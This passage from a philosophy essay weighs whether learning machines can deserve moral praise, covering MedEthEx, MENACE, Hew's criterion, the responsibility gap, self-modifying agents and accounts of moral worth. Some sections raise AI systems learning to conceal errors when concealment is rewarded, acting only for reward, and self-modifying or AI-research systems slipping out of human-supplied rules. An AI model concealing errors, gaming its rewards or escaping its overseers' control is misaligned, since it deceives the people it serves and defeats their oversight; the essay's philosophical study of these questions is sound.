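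These scales allow 18 possible cases of the dilemma. After training on four of them, the program gave the accepted answer in the other 14. The learned rules favour accepting in 11 of the 18 cases and trying again in the other seven. The result is less impressive because the cases are very similar and the project's own ethicist helped decide the right answers. But MedEthEx meets the learning condition in a modest way. It had no rule for weighing harm against autonomy before training, and it revises its rules if an expert enters a new case that they get wrong.

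The experience condition is harder for MedEthEx to meet, because the program has no contact with patients. A person judges how serious the harm is and how freely the patient decided, then types in the numbers. Only the people supplying these numbers connect the program's rules with patients. If someone relabelled the three duties "price", "colour" and "weight", the program would learn exactly the same rules from the same numbers.

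The Andersons later used the learned principle in a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medication and decides when to alert a human overseer. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, and the program adjusts the scores as time passes. This program comes closer to meeting the experience condition because its decisions depend on what the patient has done, but it applies a principle that another program learned.

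Anderson and colleagues began with an adviser partly because they expected the public to accept one more easily than a machine that made ethical decisions for itself. People still decide whether to follow an adviser's recommendation. If a doctor follows MedEthEx's advice because she cares about her patient, she deserves the credit for that choice.

### Floridi and Sanders's three criteria

The complaint about relabelled duties assumes that a moral agent needs states that are about something. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject that assumption and defend what they call "mind-less morality". They use three criteria for being an agent:

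- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** the system can change the rules by which it changes its state.

Adaptability is a more exact version of the learning condition, although it doesn't require that the change come from experience of the world.

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that someone chooses to observe when describing it. A nurse who observes only the dispensing system's messages and an engineer who observes its program are using different levels. The same system may count as an agent at the nurse's level but not at the engineer's.

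Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the hospital measures how long the dispensing system takes to correct a wrong entry and sets a maximum of five minutes. A single correction that took six minutes would make the system evil. If the hospital instead counted wrong entries and set the threshold at zero, the pharmacist's wrong entry would make her evil, even though she earned credit for her honesty that same evening.

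Floridi and Sanders use "evil" in a milder sense than usual, because they separate morality from responsibility. Their moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility, and can include animals and organisations. This definition can be useful for monitoring software, since a hospital can limit what a system does without first deciding whether it has a mind. But meeting the definition doesn't show that a system can deserve praise or blame.

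Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller objected that the three criteria leave out what makes an agent *moral*. The threshold does not fully answer this objection, because it sorts an agent's actions by a standard the agent may not understand. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) also thinks that accounts based on what computers can do miss the central issue, which he takes to be whether computers can have the right kinds of intentional states.

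### A learner made of matchboxes

Even a very simple machine can be adaptable. Around 1960 the British researcher Donald Michie built MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stood for a position the machine could face and held coloured beads for the possible moves. A human operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and played that move. If MENACE won, the operator added three more beads of the drawn colour to each box used in the game. If it lost, the operator removed the drawn bead from each box.

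On an empty board there are really only three different opening moves, a corner, an edge or the centre, because rotating the board makes the others equivalent. Suppose the opening box holds 4 beads for each. The probability of opening in a corner is 4/12, or 1/3. If MENACE opens in a corner and wins, the box then holds 7 corner beads out of 15, and the probability rises to 7/15, or about 0.47. If it loses instead, 3 of the remaining 11 beads are corner beads, and the probability falls to 3/11, or about 0.27. After w wins and l losses with this opening, and no games with the others, the probability is

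(4 + 3w − l) / (12 + 3w − l)

Four losses in a row would therefore eliminate the corner opening altogether.

Whether this counts as adaptability depends on the level of abstraction. An observer sees no change in how MENACE plays during one game, but sees it improve over a hundred. The operator, who can look inside the boxes, can treat the number of beads as part of the machine's state and describe the same hundred games using fixed rules for drawing, adding and removing beads. MENACE also meets the autonomy criterion only if the description includes the operator, because someone has to open the matchboxes.

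The pharmacist's brain also follows fixed laws, and she still learns. The useful level of description for judging praise is the one that includes the factors in her decisions, such as the size of the dose and the danger of delay. At that level, she clearly learned from her colleague's mistake.

MENACE earns no moral credit, even on the description that makes it adaptable. Noughts and crosses has no moral stakes, but MENACE would earn no credit even in a task that did. Suppose that the boxes stood for different dosing errors and the beads for "report" and "wait", and that the operator added beads whenever a report helped a patient. The machine would come to report more often. But it would learn to conceal errors just as readily if the operator rewarded concealment, since the learning rule and the rewards both come from a human. The beads record only how much a move has been rewarded, so a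 rewarded report would have the same effect on them whether it saved a life or only pleased an auditor.

People learn from rewards too. Parents praise children for owning up long before the children understand why honesty matters, and Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts. But a child can later ask what the praise was for and decide to be more honest than her parents taught her to be. The pharmacist who hid two mistakes and confessed the third may have made such a decision, and she may deserve some of her credit for changing herself. MENACE contributes nothing to its own improvement except the games it plays.

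A program that could rewrite its own learning rule would be less passive. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's levels to show differences between people and computers, and asks whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. This worry is close to what Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap. Whether the program deserved praise would also depend on what guided the changes. A program that rewrote its rules at random would be highly adaptable but would deserve no more credit than MENACE.

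### What DeBaets adds

DeBaets writes that her requirements have much in common with Floridi and Sanders's three criteria. She also requires learning, by which she means that the agent must adapt how it makes decisions, not merely collect data. In a simple form, a machine would learn from the consequences of its actions how to follow its moral rules better. In a more advanced form, it would rewrite the rules themselves based on what it had learned, which she compares to the beginnings of virtue.

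Her other requirements would exclude MENACE. In the most important one, DeBaets counts an action as moral in character only if it has a "non-accidental orientation toward the good". This gives Johnson and Miller a way to separate moral agents from other agents. The matchboxes that learned to report errors lack this orientation, since a different operator could have used the same beads to teach them to hide errors. DeBaets thinks that designers could build the orientation into a machine's basic programming, but she also says that the machine must *desire* to be moral. Giving a program a goal may not be enough to make it want anything, and she does not explain how designers would get from a goal to a desire.

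DeBaets also requires empathy, which includes recognising that others have thoughts and needs of their own. A robot rushing to give aid must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack. She suggests that sensors could detect body language, signs of stress and tone of voice, which seems possible without the machine feeling anything. Yet she also says that emotion is necessary for machine morality. Whether or not it is, detecting these cues matters for the experience condition, because a system that cannot tell when a patient is in pain lacks information that should affect its decisions.

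Embodiment is the least demanding condition. DeBaets requires an agent to have real effects in the physical world, but its body can be far from its processor or spread over several places. The dispensing system qualifies because it releases drugs. The requirement would exclude programs whose actions are purely virtual, and it is not obvious why it should. A program that gave a patient honest advice would deserve no less credit for its honesty if the patient ignored it.

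DeBaets also argues that following rules does not make something a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to act when its rules conflict and sometimes set them aside. MedEthEx was built to handle conflicts between duties, and it does so within its 18 cases. But it cannot detect when a case involves something its scales leave out. If another patient urgently needed the same drug, fairness would matter, but the program could not take it into account until someone added a fourth duty.

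### What current language models learn, and what they keep

Language models can learn in three ways, and the results last for different lengths of time:

| Form of learning | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights, which are the numbers that fix how the network turns inputs into outputs | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Learning within a conversation | The text the model is working from | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out |
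| Stored memory | Notes or records kept outside the model | Until a person or the system deletes them |

Training with reinforcement learning resembles how MENACE learned, since it makes answers that score well more likely. But each of MENACE's boxes was separate, so what it learned in one position didn't affect its play in another. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so what it learns from one case can change its behaviour in new cases. This makes generalisation possible, but it also means that a bad lesson can affect the model's behaviour in other cases.

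Developers usually stop changing a model's weights when they release it. If the dispensing system runs on such a model and a nurse tells it that her ward now uses a stronger solution, it can calculate doses correctly for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation, without stored memory, it will go back to using the old concentration.

Learning within a conversation can be described as a change of input or as a change of rule, depending on the level of abstraction. Suppose that one step in a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2. Without the nurse's message, the input is 3 and the result is 6. With her message, the input is 4 and the result is 8. But keeping the input at 3 and raising the weight to 8/3 would also give 8. In *Learning without training*, Dherin and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, in a simplified version of the blocks that make up a language model,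 earlier text has the same effect on a block's output as a particular change to the block's weights. The stored weights do not change, however, so the effect disappears when the text is removed.

Stored memory lasts longer. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to include a user's past conversations as well as saved facts. In September 2025 Anthropic introduced a tool that lets its Claude models create, edit and delete files that remain available in later conversations. Neither feature changes the model's weights. With a file tool like Claude's, the dispensing system could record that it misread the strength of a solution and should check the label next time. This would be a better kind of learning than MENACE's, because the note would contain the reason for the change. But anyone with access to the file could remove the lesson or replace it with a bad one.

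Researchers have also tried to make new learning permanent by changing a model's weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own study material about passages of text and then updated its weights on that material. Without seeing the passages again, the model answered 47.0% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as the updates accumulated, it did worse on passages it had learned earlier. A dispensing system with this problem might learn the rules of a new ward and forget those of an old one.

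An agent can probably deserve praise even if it can no longer learn. If a brain injury left the pharmacist unable to form new long-term memories, she could still find the wrong entry, understand the danger and report it, and she would deserve credit for doing so even though she would forget it by the next week. At most, the learning condition requires that past experience formed her way of deciding. If training counts as experience, a language model with fixed weights meets this weaker requirement. Without some lasting memory, though, it cannot earn the further credit that people get for working over the years to become more honest.

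It is less clear whether training counts, because the text a model learns from mostly records other people's experience. That alone should not disqualify it, since the pharmacist also learned most of what she knows about drugs from books and teachers. But she can check what she read against what happens to her patients, while a model that only exchanges text with users has to rely on what they tell it. The dispensing system is better placed because it can compare a nurse's statement with the cabinet's count and revise its conclusion about the dose. On Bechtel's view, this kind of contact with the world could help make the system's internal states represent the dose, though Keshet would say that those states still mean nothing to the system itself.

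## Whether the agent's rules come from someone else

Even a program that learns a great deal may do so by a method somebody else chose. MENACE's operator decided that a win was worth three extra beads, and nothing MENACE did could change that number. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Hew argues that every machine people know how to build is like this at some level, so none of them can deserve praise or blame, and the humans behind them keep all the responsibility for what they do. The argument is attractive because it does not require settling what consciousness is or whether people have free will.

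### From the mousetrap to a general criterion

A mousetrap releases its bar when the pressure on its trigger passes a threshold. Nobody thinks it deserves credit for catching a mouse. Hew's explanation is that its rules all came from the people who designed, built and set it. He adds that if a mousetrap could deserve praise, so could any intelligent agent in the engineers' sense, because a mousetrap is an agent of the simplest type.

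The general version traces a system's rules back through their sources. A system S got its rules from a source S′, which got its rules from a source S″, and so on. Most systems have several sources, and each of those has its own, so there are usually many such chains. S is not a moral agent if every chain reaches, in a finite number of steps, a human who is outside all the systems earlier in that chain.

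The criterion requires this of *every* chain, so S does not meet it if even one chain never reaches an outside human. It specifies an *outside* human to account for people who do a machine's job. Someone who crouches by a mouse hole with a net also senses the mouse and acts on it, but she may deserve praise if she is following her own rules, and may not if somebody forced her to do it.

Escaping the criterion does not show that a system deserves moral praise. A river escapes it, because no human laid down the rules that determine its course, but people do not give rivers moral praise. When a system does not escape, Hew assigns all the responsibility for it to the humans from whom its rules ultimately came, and leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them.

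He finds a precedent in Aristotle, who called an act compulsory when its "moving principle" lies outside the agent, and he takes a system's rules to be this principle. The comparison is loose, because the man in Aristotle's example who is carried off by the wind contributes nothing to his movement, while a machine following somebody else's rules still does the processing that leads to the act.

### Machines that rewrite their own rules

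Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf came closest to this argument before Hew. Their paper *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* discusses the tables that control artificial agents, which list what a machine does next for each state it can be in and each input it can receive. One line of the dispensing system's table might make it send an alert when the entry doesn't match the cabinet's count. The designer can tell whether the system is able to change its table, but a nurse who sees only the messages cannot.

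Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf conclude that an agent that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They then consider an agent that can modify its whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They argue that the designer still has strong moral responsibility, which leaves open whether the agent could be responsible as well.

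Hew rules that out for any machine people now know how to build. If a machine modifies its own table, he argues, some part of the table does the modifying, and that part stays as the programmer wrote it. The machine is then really two machines, one that changes and one that changes it. Suppose the dispensing system learns from experience which errors need an urgent alert:

| Place in the chain | What it is | What can change it |
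|---|---|---|
| S | The rules for deciding which errors are urgent | The learning program |
| S′ | The learning program | Only the engineers |
| S″ | The engineers who wrote the learning program | They are humans outside the system, so the chain ends here |

Hew finds the same pattern in other techniques. In evolutionary computing, candidate solutions multiply and compete, but a programmer decides how they vary and which survive. Some adaptive systems can modify how they adapt, but they do so by a logic that people supplied. Powers had explored a machine that would generate its own moral maxims and test them for consistency, as Kant's ethics requires. Hew objects that this machine would need a rule for accepting each new maxim, and that this rule would come from the programmer.

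For its rules not to come from humans, a system would have to rewrite the part of itself that writes its rules. The system and that part would then supply each other's rules, so tracing the rules back would never lead to a human. In Hew's illustration, a machine builds another machine, which alters the first until its rules bear no resemblance to the originals. Hew credits Alan Turing with suggesting in 1947 that a machine might change its instructions beyond recognition. Hew claims that such a loop is beyond foreseeable technology, but not that it is impossible. He thinks neural networks might offer a way to build one, because their units could set rules for each other, but a network does not qualify if its weights come from training by humans.

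It is hard to say what counts as a loop. Suppose two thermostats set each other's target temperature. Each gets its target from the other, so that chain never reaches a human, but nobody would think the thermostats could deserve praise. Hew could reply that a target is only a number, and that the factory supplied the procedure each thermostat uses to set the other's target. This is a sensible reply, but it makes the verdict depend on how finely someone divides a system into parts, and people can be divided in the same way.

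### What an adult supplies for herself

The pharmacist also got rules from other people. Her parents gave her their genes and taught her to own up to mistakes, and her university taught her pharmacy. If they were her only suppliers, every chain would reach another person at the first step, and she would be in the same position as the mousetrap. Reviewers of Hew's paper asked about an adult in her right mind, and Hew replied that such a person is one of the suppliers of her own rules. Unlike the mousetrap, the pharmacist therefore has a chain that leads back to herself endlessly and never reaches another person.

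Hew stipulates, without argument, that adults supply some of their own rules, so that his criterion agrees with the common view that adults are moral agents. He does not explain how a child who gets her rules from others becomes an adult who supplies some of her own.

The pharmacist's own history suggests an explanation. She saw a colleague's silence harm a patient, thought about it, and decided always to report her mistakes at once. That rule seems to be her own work, but she arrived at it using an ability to learn and reflect that she did not give herself. Let S be the habits that experience has changed in her, and let S′ be the basic biological processes by which experience changes them. As far as anyone knows, her experiences have not changed S′. Her parents passed S′ on to her without designing it, and it came from evolution, which is not a human being.

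If her parents count as suppliers of these processes, the pharmacist fails the criterion. If they do not, she passes, but only because nobody designed the way she learns. Hew gives a different reason, and this one makes an agent's origin matter in an odd way. Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of the dispensing system. The duplicate passes because no human supplied its rules, while the manufactured original fails. Passing does not earn the duplicate praise, but it is hard to see why the original should lose its chance of praise because an engineer, not lightning, assembled it.

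Experience raises a similar difficulty. The pharmacist learned partly from what happened to her colleague's patient. If events can supply rules, then a machine that learns from events on the ward has rules that trace back to the course of an illness, which no human supplied. Otherwise, the pharmacist's experience doesn't give her any rules of her own either.

Hew warns other philosophers against setting a condition that only a human could meet and then concluding that machines fail it. He believes he has avoided this, because his condition is only that an agent supply its own rule-supplying mechanisms, whatever the agent is made of. But if the condition is strict enough to exclude a machine with a fixed way of learning, he needs to show that people meet it. If it is loose enough that people meet it by changing their habits after thinking about them, a machine that did something similar might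 meet it too.

### Robots with engineered histories

Hakli and Mäkelä hold that being engineered would undermine even a very capable robot's autonomy. Their reason, which doesn't depend on how many people supplied the robot's rules, comes from an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly remove Beth's competing values and install Ann's. On reflection, Beth now approves of her life as fully as Ann approves of hers. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are alike in every relevant respect, the difference must come from their histories.

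Unlike Beth, a new robot has no values for brainwashers to remove. Mele covers this case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values already in place. He calls such values compelled, meaning that the agent cannot get rid of them and did not arrange this itself. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. A robot may learn many new aims, but only if something motivates it to learn in the first place. In reinforcement learning this is the reward function, which scores the results of the robot's actions. Engineers write the reward function and the robot cannot discard it, so the aims the robot learns from it are not authentically its own.

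They contrast the robot with a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with killing, gives up nearly all his values and ends up as a peace activist. The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because the discomfort that started the change may have come from sympathy for his victims, which he probably did not choose any more than he chose his father. People cannot simply decide to stop minding pain or wanting company, and much of what they value develops from such drives.

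Hakli and Mäkelä also say that compulsion in Mele's sense need not come from another agent. This lets them treat the dispensing system and its duplicate created by lightning alike, but it also makes it harder to deny that evolution compels humans. They could argue that human drives leave people more room for change than a reward function leaves a robot. That may be true of many robots, but it depends on how much a particular robot can change, and engineers might build one that could change more.

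Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking only at goals. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. It may recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it and set itself smaller goals. But its designers gave it the goal of getting people to seek help, and that goal makes its caution sensible. Popa accepts that such a system is an agent in a minimal sense but denies that it can be morally responsible. She contrasts it with animals, whose goals, such as survival, did not come from a research programme.

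The designers chose the machine's goal, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for that choice but a weaker reason to deny the machine any credit. The pharmacist can still deserve praise for what she does to dispense drugs safely, even though a hospital gave her that goal. Popa would say that she accepted the job and could have refused it, which is true, but she didn't choose as a child to grow up caring about other people.

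Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, points out that people generally think companies can be responsible for what they do, which raises the question of why machines cannot. People write all of a company's rules. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that groups are responsible in their own right, because the members design the group and control everything it does. They accept that this argument does not fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous human control once built. Hew's criterion gives no clear answer about the hospital, because many of the people who write its rules work there and so are not outside it. The criterion might therefore not rule out the hospital, although it does rule out the dispensing system inside it.

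### The same argument turned on people

Stories like Beth's can also raise doubts about human responsibility. *Manipulation and Moral Standing* describes the general strategy, which is to imagine someone who meets every compatibilist condition for responsibility, such as responding to reasons, but who is the product of deterministic manipulation. If she is not responsible, and if ordinary people in a deterministic world do not differ from her in any way that matters, then they are not responsible either.

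Mele's best-known version involves a zygote, or fertilised egg. A goddess in a deterministic universe wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out how to assemble a zygote that will grow into a rational, self-controlled man named Ernie, who will bring the event about after careful deliberation. Many people feel that Ernie is not responsible for what he does. But an ordinary zygote that nobody planned, in the same universe, leads just as surely to whatever the adult will do. Anyone who excuses Ernie then has to explain why the goddess's plan makes a difference.

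Derk Pereboom's version moves from manipulation to ordinary life in four steps. In each, a man named Plum kills someone for selfish reasons after deliberating in a way that meets the compatibilists' conditions:

1. Neuroscientists produce his reasoning from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community train him to reason that way when he is too young to resist.
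4. He has a normal upbringing in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens.

Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them. The dispensing system resembles the programmed Plum, and the pharmacist, if determinism is true, resembles the Plum with a normal upbringing. Anyone who accepts Pereboom's argument must therefore deny credit to both the system and the pharmacist, and to praise only the pharmacist, one has to show where in the series responsibility begins.

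Hew reports that Benjamin Matheson distinguishes strong programming, which always makes an agent reason and behave as the program dictates, from weak programming, whose effects the agent can overcome. Matheson argues that a weakly programmed machine could be responsible, because the programming gives it a starting character without overriding anything. If the hospital installed a filter that deleted any message criticising a senior doctor, the filter would be strong programming, because it would override whatever the dispensing system had concluded. Training that inclined the system to be honest, but left it open to argument about when to be discreet, would be weak programming.

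Weak programming is different from an agent supplying its own program, though Hew suggests it might be seen that way. A weakly programmed machine could get its whole starting character and its way of learning from engineers. It would fail Hew's criterion, but Matheson would still allow it to earn credit. Matheson's view must also account for Mele's devil, who leaves the agent with compelled values without overriding anything. But a value is not compelled if the agent can give it up through its own efforts. The disagreement with Hakli and Mäkelä is therefore about whether any robot could give up its basic goals in this way.

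In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies to Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although such agents would be much harder to build under some theories than others. In 2023 he had counted design among the reasons why artificial systems would usually not be responsible, but in the newer paper he treats it as a difficulty that engineers might overcome.

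### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

The rule that all responsibility returns to humans conflicts with Andreas Matthias's argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, people accept the loss without blaming the technician.

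Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the decision depended on pictures the vehicle collected on Mars. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then knocks down a child while galloping in its owners' flat. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

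Matthias describes how programmers lose control step by step. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct any error, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it, because the network holds no list of what it has learned. When a machine learns by trial and error while it is in use, its makers have to allow errors, since it could not improve without them. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the program. Matthias concludes that people now lack enough control over some machines to be fairly held responsible for what the machines do.

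Hew accepts that such machines are unpredictable but rejects the conclusion, because the people who choose to build or use them are responsible for the results. Anyone who coerces those people takes on their share of the responsibility. The obscurity of modern software makes responsibility harder to divide, but none of it passes to the machine. Hew treats Matthias as someone who would hold machines responsible, but strictly, Matthias attributes only the *behaviour* to the machine, which is compatible with nobody being responsible for it.

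Matthias also thinks that society cannot do without these machines, which weakens the claim that people freely choose the risk. But people can sometimes refuse a technology. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* notes that several scholars and organisations have called for a ban on artificial agents, such as military robots, that remove humans from decision-making. Hew's case for holding people responsible is stronger where they can realistically refuse the technology.

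A reviewer asked Hew whether responsibility might dwindle if a human built a machine, that machine built a more sophisticated one, and so on for a huge number of generations. Hew first considers a series of machines in which each assembles the next by a fixed procedure, until one assembles a mousetrap. This trap is no different from one made by hand, so it deserves no more praise, and the person who started the process is still responsible for it. No number of generations would therefore make responsibility disappear.

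That works for a known product. For an unpredictable one, Hew imagines someone who switches on a machine without knowing what it will build, and he holds her responsible for whatever comes out. If she later learns that the machine contained a long series of machines, each building the next, it would be strange for the discovery to reduce her responsibility, though Hew admits that such a reduction would not be an outright contradiction. He shows that the number of steps alone does not matter, but a long series could still matter if it made the result impossible to foresee. She is certainly responsible for taking the risk, but it does not follow that she deserves credit or blame for every later act.

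Under Hew's rule, some human is always responsible. This is useful when someone must compensate an injured patient, but it fits praise less well. Suppose the dispensing system learns on the ward to warn nurses about a combination of drugs that none of its engineers knew was dangerous. Under the rule, all the praise for the warning belongs to humans. The engineers deserve praise for building a system that could learn this, but none of them warned the nurses. If the system does not deserve credit for the warning either, perhaps nobody does.

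### Whether the argument still holds in 2026

Hew wrote before large language models existed, and his conclusion covers only the technologies he could foresee. It might seem doubtful now that models generate some of the data used to train other models, agents can modify their own code, and AI systems do part of the work of AI research.

When one model writes training data for the next, the rules still trace back to people. The newest model gets some of its rules from an earlier model, which got its rules from a still earlier one, and the first model learned from text that humans wrote. People also chose the training method at every stage. By Hew's criterion, none of these models is a moral agent, and his mousetrap example rebuts the claim that enough generations would change this.

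The criterion assigns responsibility awkwardly. Millions of people wrote the first model's training text, and each is a human at the end of a chain. If a model learned part of its honesty from a stranger's letter to a newspaper, the letter-writer is partly responsible for the dispensing system's report. Hew could say her share is tiny, since he leaves open how to divide responsibility. A better answer is that she was not supplying rules to anyone, but then who counts as a supplier depends on what they intended or could have foreseen, and the criterion includes neither.

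Self-modifying agents come closer to a loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, including the code it uses to make further changes. Over many rounds of rewriting and testing, its success rate on one set of programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%. But the language model that proposed the changes kept the same weights, and the researchers fixed the procedure for choosing which versions to develop further. Hew predicted this arrangement of a changing part inside an unchanging one. The unchanging part is much further from the agent's particular decisions than it was in MENACE, but the criterion doesn't depend on that distance.

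AI systems that do AI research could become able to change even the outermost part. As long as people decide what these systems work on and approve the results, every chain still ends with humans. But Hew assumed that nobody knew how to build a system that could rewrite its own rule-supplying mechanism. If models can do more and more of the work of designing and training models, people may remain at the end of the chain because they insist on supervising, rather than because the technology still requires it.

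Whether such work would make a loop also depends on what counts as one system. If one of Anthropic's Claude models helps to build its successor and the two are different systems, the chain runs from one to the other, as from parent to child, and leads back to humans. If "Claude" is one system that changes over time, as a person does, then Claude supplies some of its own rules, which is the ground on which Hew exempts human adults. His criterion does not settle which description is right.

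Published documents show that developers still supply the rules quite directly. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and whose instructions should take priority in a conflict. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company hopes its models will have. Anthropic uses the document in training, partly by having Claude models produce training material based on it. Even then, the material is meant to instil a character that humans described.

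Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to hold these values as its own. But it acknowledges that training on the constitution influences whether Claude endorses it, so the endorsement is not strong evidence that the constitution is right. Beth also approved of her new life, but her approval could not show that her values were her own, because the brainwashers had produced both.

A good upbringing has some of the same effect. The pharmacist's parents taught her to be honest, and she now approves of honesty partly because they did. But they could raise her only once, and her friends, her teachers and her own experience also shaped her. Developers can test many versions of a model and choose which one to release. Their influence resembles a parent's, but they have far more control over the result. That control is a better reason to doubt that a model's character is its own than the fact that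 its rules came from humans, since much of what the pharmacist believes also came from other people.

This reason could also weaken. Suppose the developer's document tells the dispensing system always to inform the ward first. The system finds that a patient's reaction needs the emergency team sooner than the rule allows, argues that the rule is wrong, and persuades the engineers, who train the next version on a new rule. The new rule can still be traced to the engineers, who approved the change. But if the pharmacist had persuaded her manager to change the same rule, people would give her credit for the idea even though it needed his approval.

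## Acting for the right reasons, and being able to fail

A pharmacist who persuades her manager to change a bad rule deserves credit only if she had a good reason for wanting the change. If she wanted it because the new rule saved her paperwork, the patients are just as well off, but most people would think less of what she did. A machine, too, deserves credit only if it acted for a good reason, regardless of who wrote its rules.

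Immanuel Kant gave the standard example in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him, but he does it because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant accepts that the shopkeeper does the right thing but denies that his honesty has moral worth.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that the shopkeeper's good conduct is an accident because his reason for it has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. She rejects the alternative explanation, that the profit motive is unreliable because he would cheat if cheating paid. Even in a world where an invisible hand made the profit motive lead reliably to right actions, she argues, his good conduct would still be an accident, just as it is an accident that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a great novel.

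This matters for machines because developers try to reward a system for exactly the behaviour they want. If they succeeded completely, the system would be perfectly reliable. But if it acted only to get the reward, it would deserve no more credit than the shopkeeper.

### Three accounts of moral worth

On Kant's own account, an act has moral worth only when the person does it "simply from duty", a phrase that *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) quotes from the *Groundwork*. The pharmacist earns credit if she reports that the dose was wrong because it is her duty to be honest about it. If she reports it only because she is fond of the patient, Kant would find this amiable but would not give it moral worth. The account is appealing because someone who cares about doing right does not seem to do right by accident.

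Arpaly argues that a person can do the right thing by accident even when he does it because he thinks it is right. In her example, an extremist named Ron believes that killing is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, but he leaves her alone because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron acts rightly but deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

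On Arpaly's account, a person deserves credit for a right act when she does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not she believes it is right. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits, 2010) defends a similar view, on which the reasons that motivate the person must coincide with the reasons that justify the act. Markovits finds that this view fits badly with utilitarianism. If reporting the dose is right only because it produces the most happiness overall, a pharmacist who thinks only of her patient is not acting for that reason, yet it would be odd to deny her credit.

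Arpaly's main example comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy from a slaveholding town, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to do what he thinks is right. When the chance comes, he can't bring himself to turn Jim in, and he concludes that he is weak and bad.

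Huck might deserve no credit for protecting Jim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads him as merely soft-hearted, which would mean he does something good by accident. Arpaly instead calls him a good boy with imperfect knowledge. On her reading, as Huck and Jim talk and share the raft, Huck keeps noticing things that show Jim to be a person just like himself, although he never thinks this through. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which his society would consider unthinkable. If he protects Jim because he has come to see him as a person, he is acting for the reason that makes protecting him right.

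Paulina Sliwa requires more in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*. She holds that a right act has moral worth if and only if concern for doing right and knowledge that the act is right together motivate it. On this account, Ron's act lacks moral worth because his belief about Tamara, though true, rests on a racist principle, so he does not know that sparing her is right. Huck's act also lacks moral worth, since he is convinced that he is doing wrong.

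Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, argues that moral worth doesn't require knowledge. Two people each text a rabbi with a moral question. One gets an answer from the rabbi, and the other gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to be right. Only the first person gains knowledge, but Sinhababu thinks both deserve the same credit for acting on the answer. This seems correct, because the second person was just as conscientious and had no reason to suspect a thief.

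Cunningham, in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, objects that Arpaly's account gives credit to people who make serious moral mistakes, as Huck does. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* tries to reconcile Huck with Kant by arguing that his actions come from an implicit commitment to Kant's principle of humanity, which requires treating people as ends in themselves. But if a person can act from duty while believing that his duty is to do the opposite, the duty account has become much more like Arpaly's.

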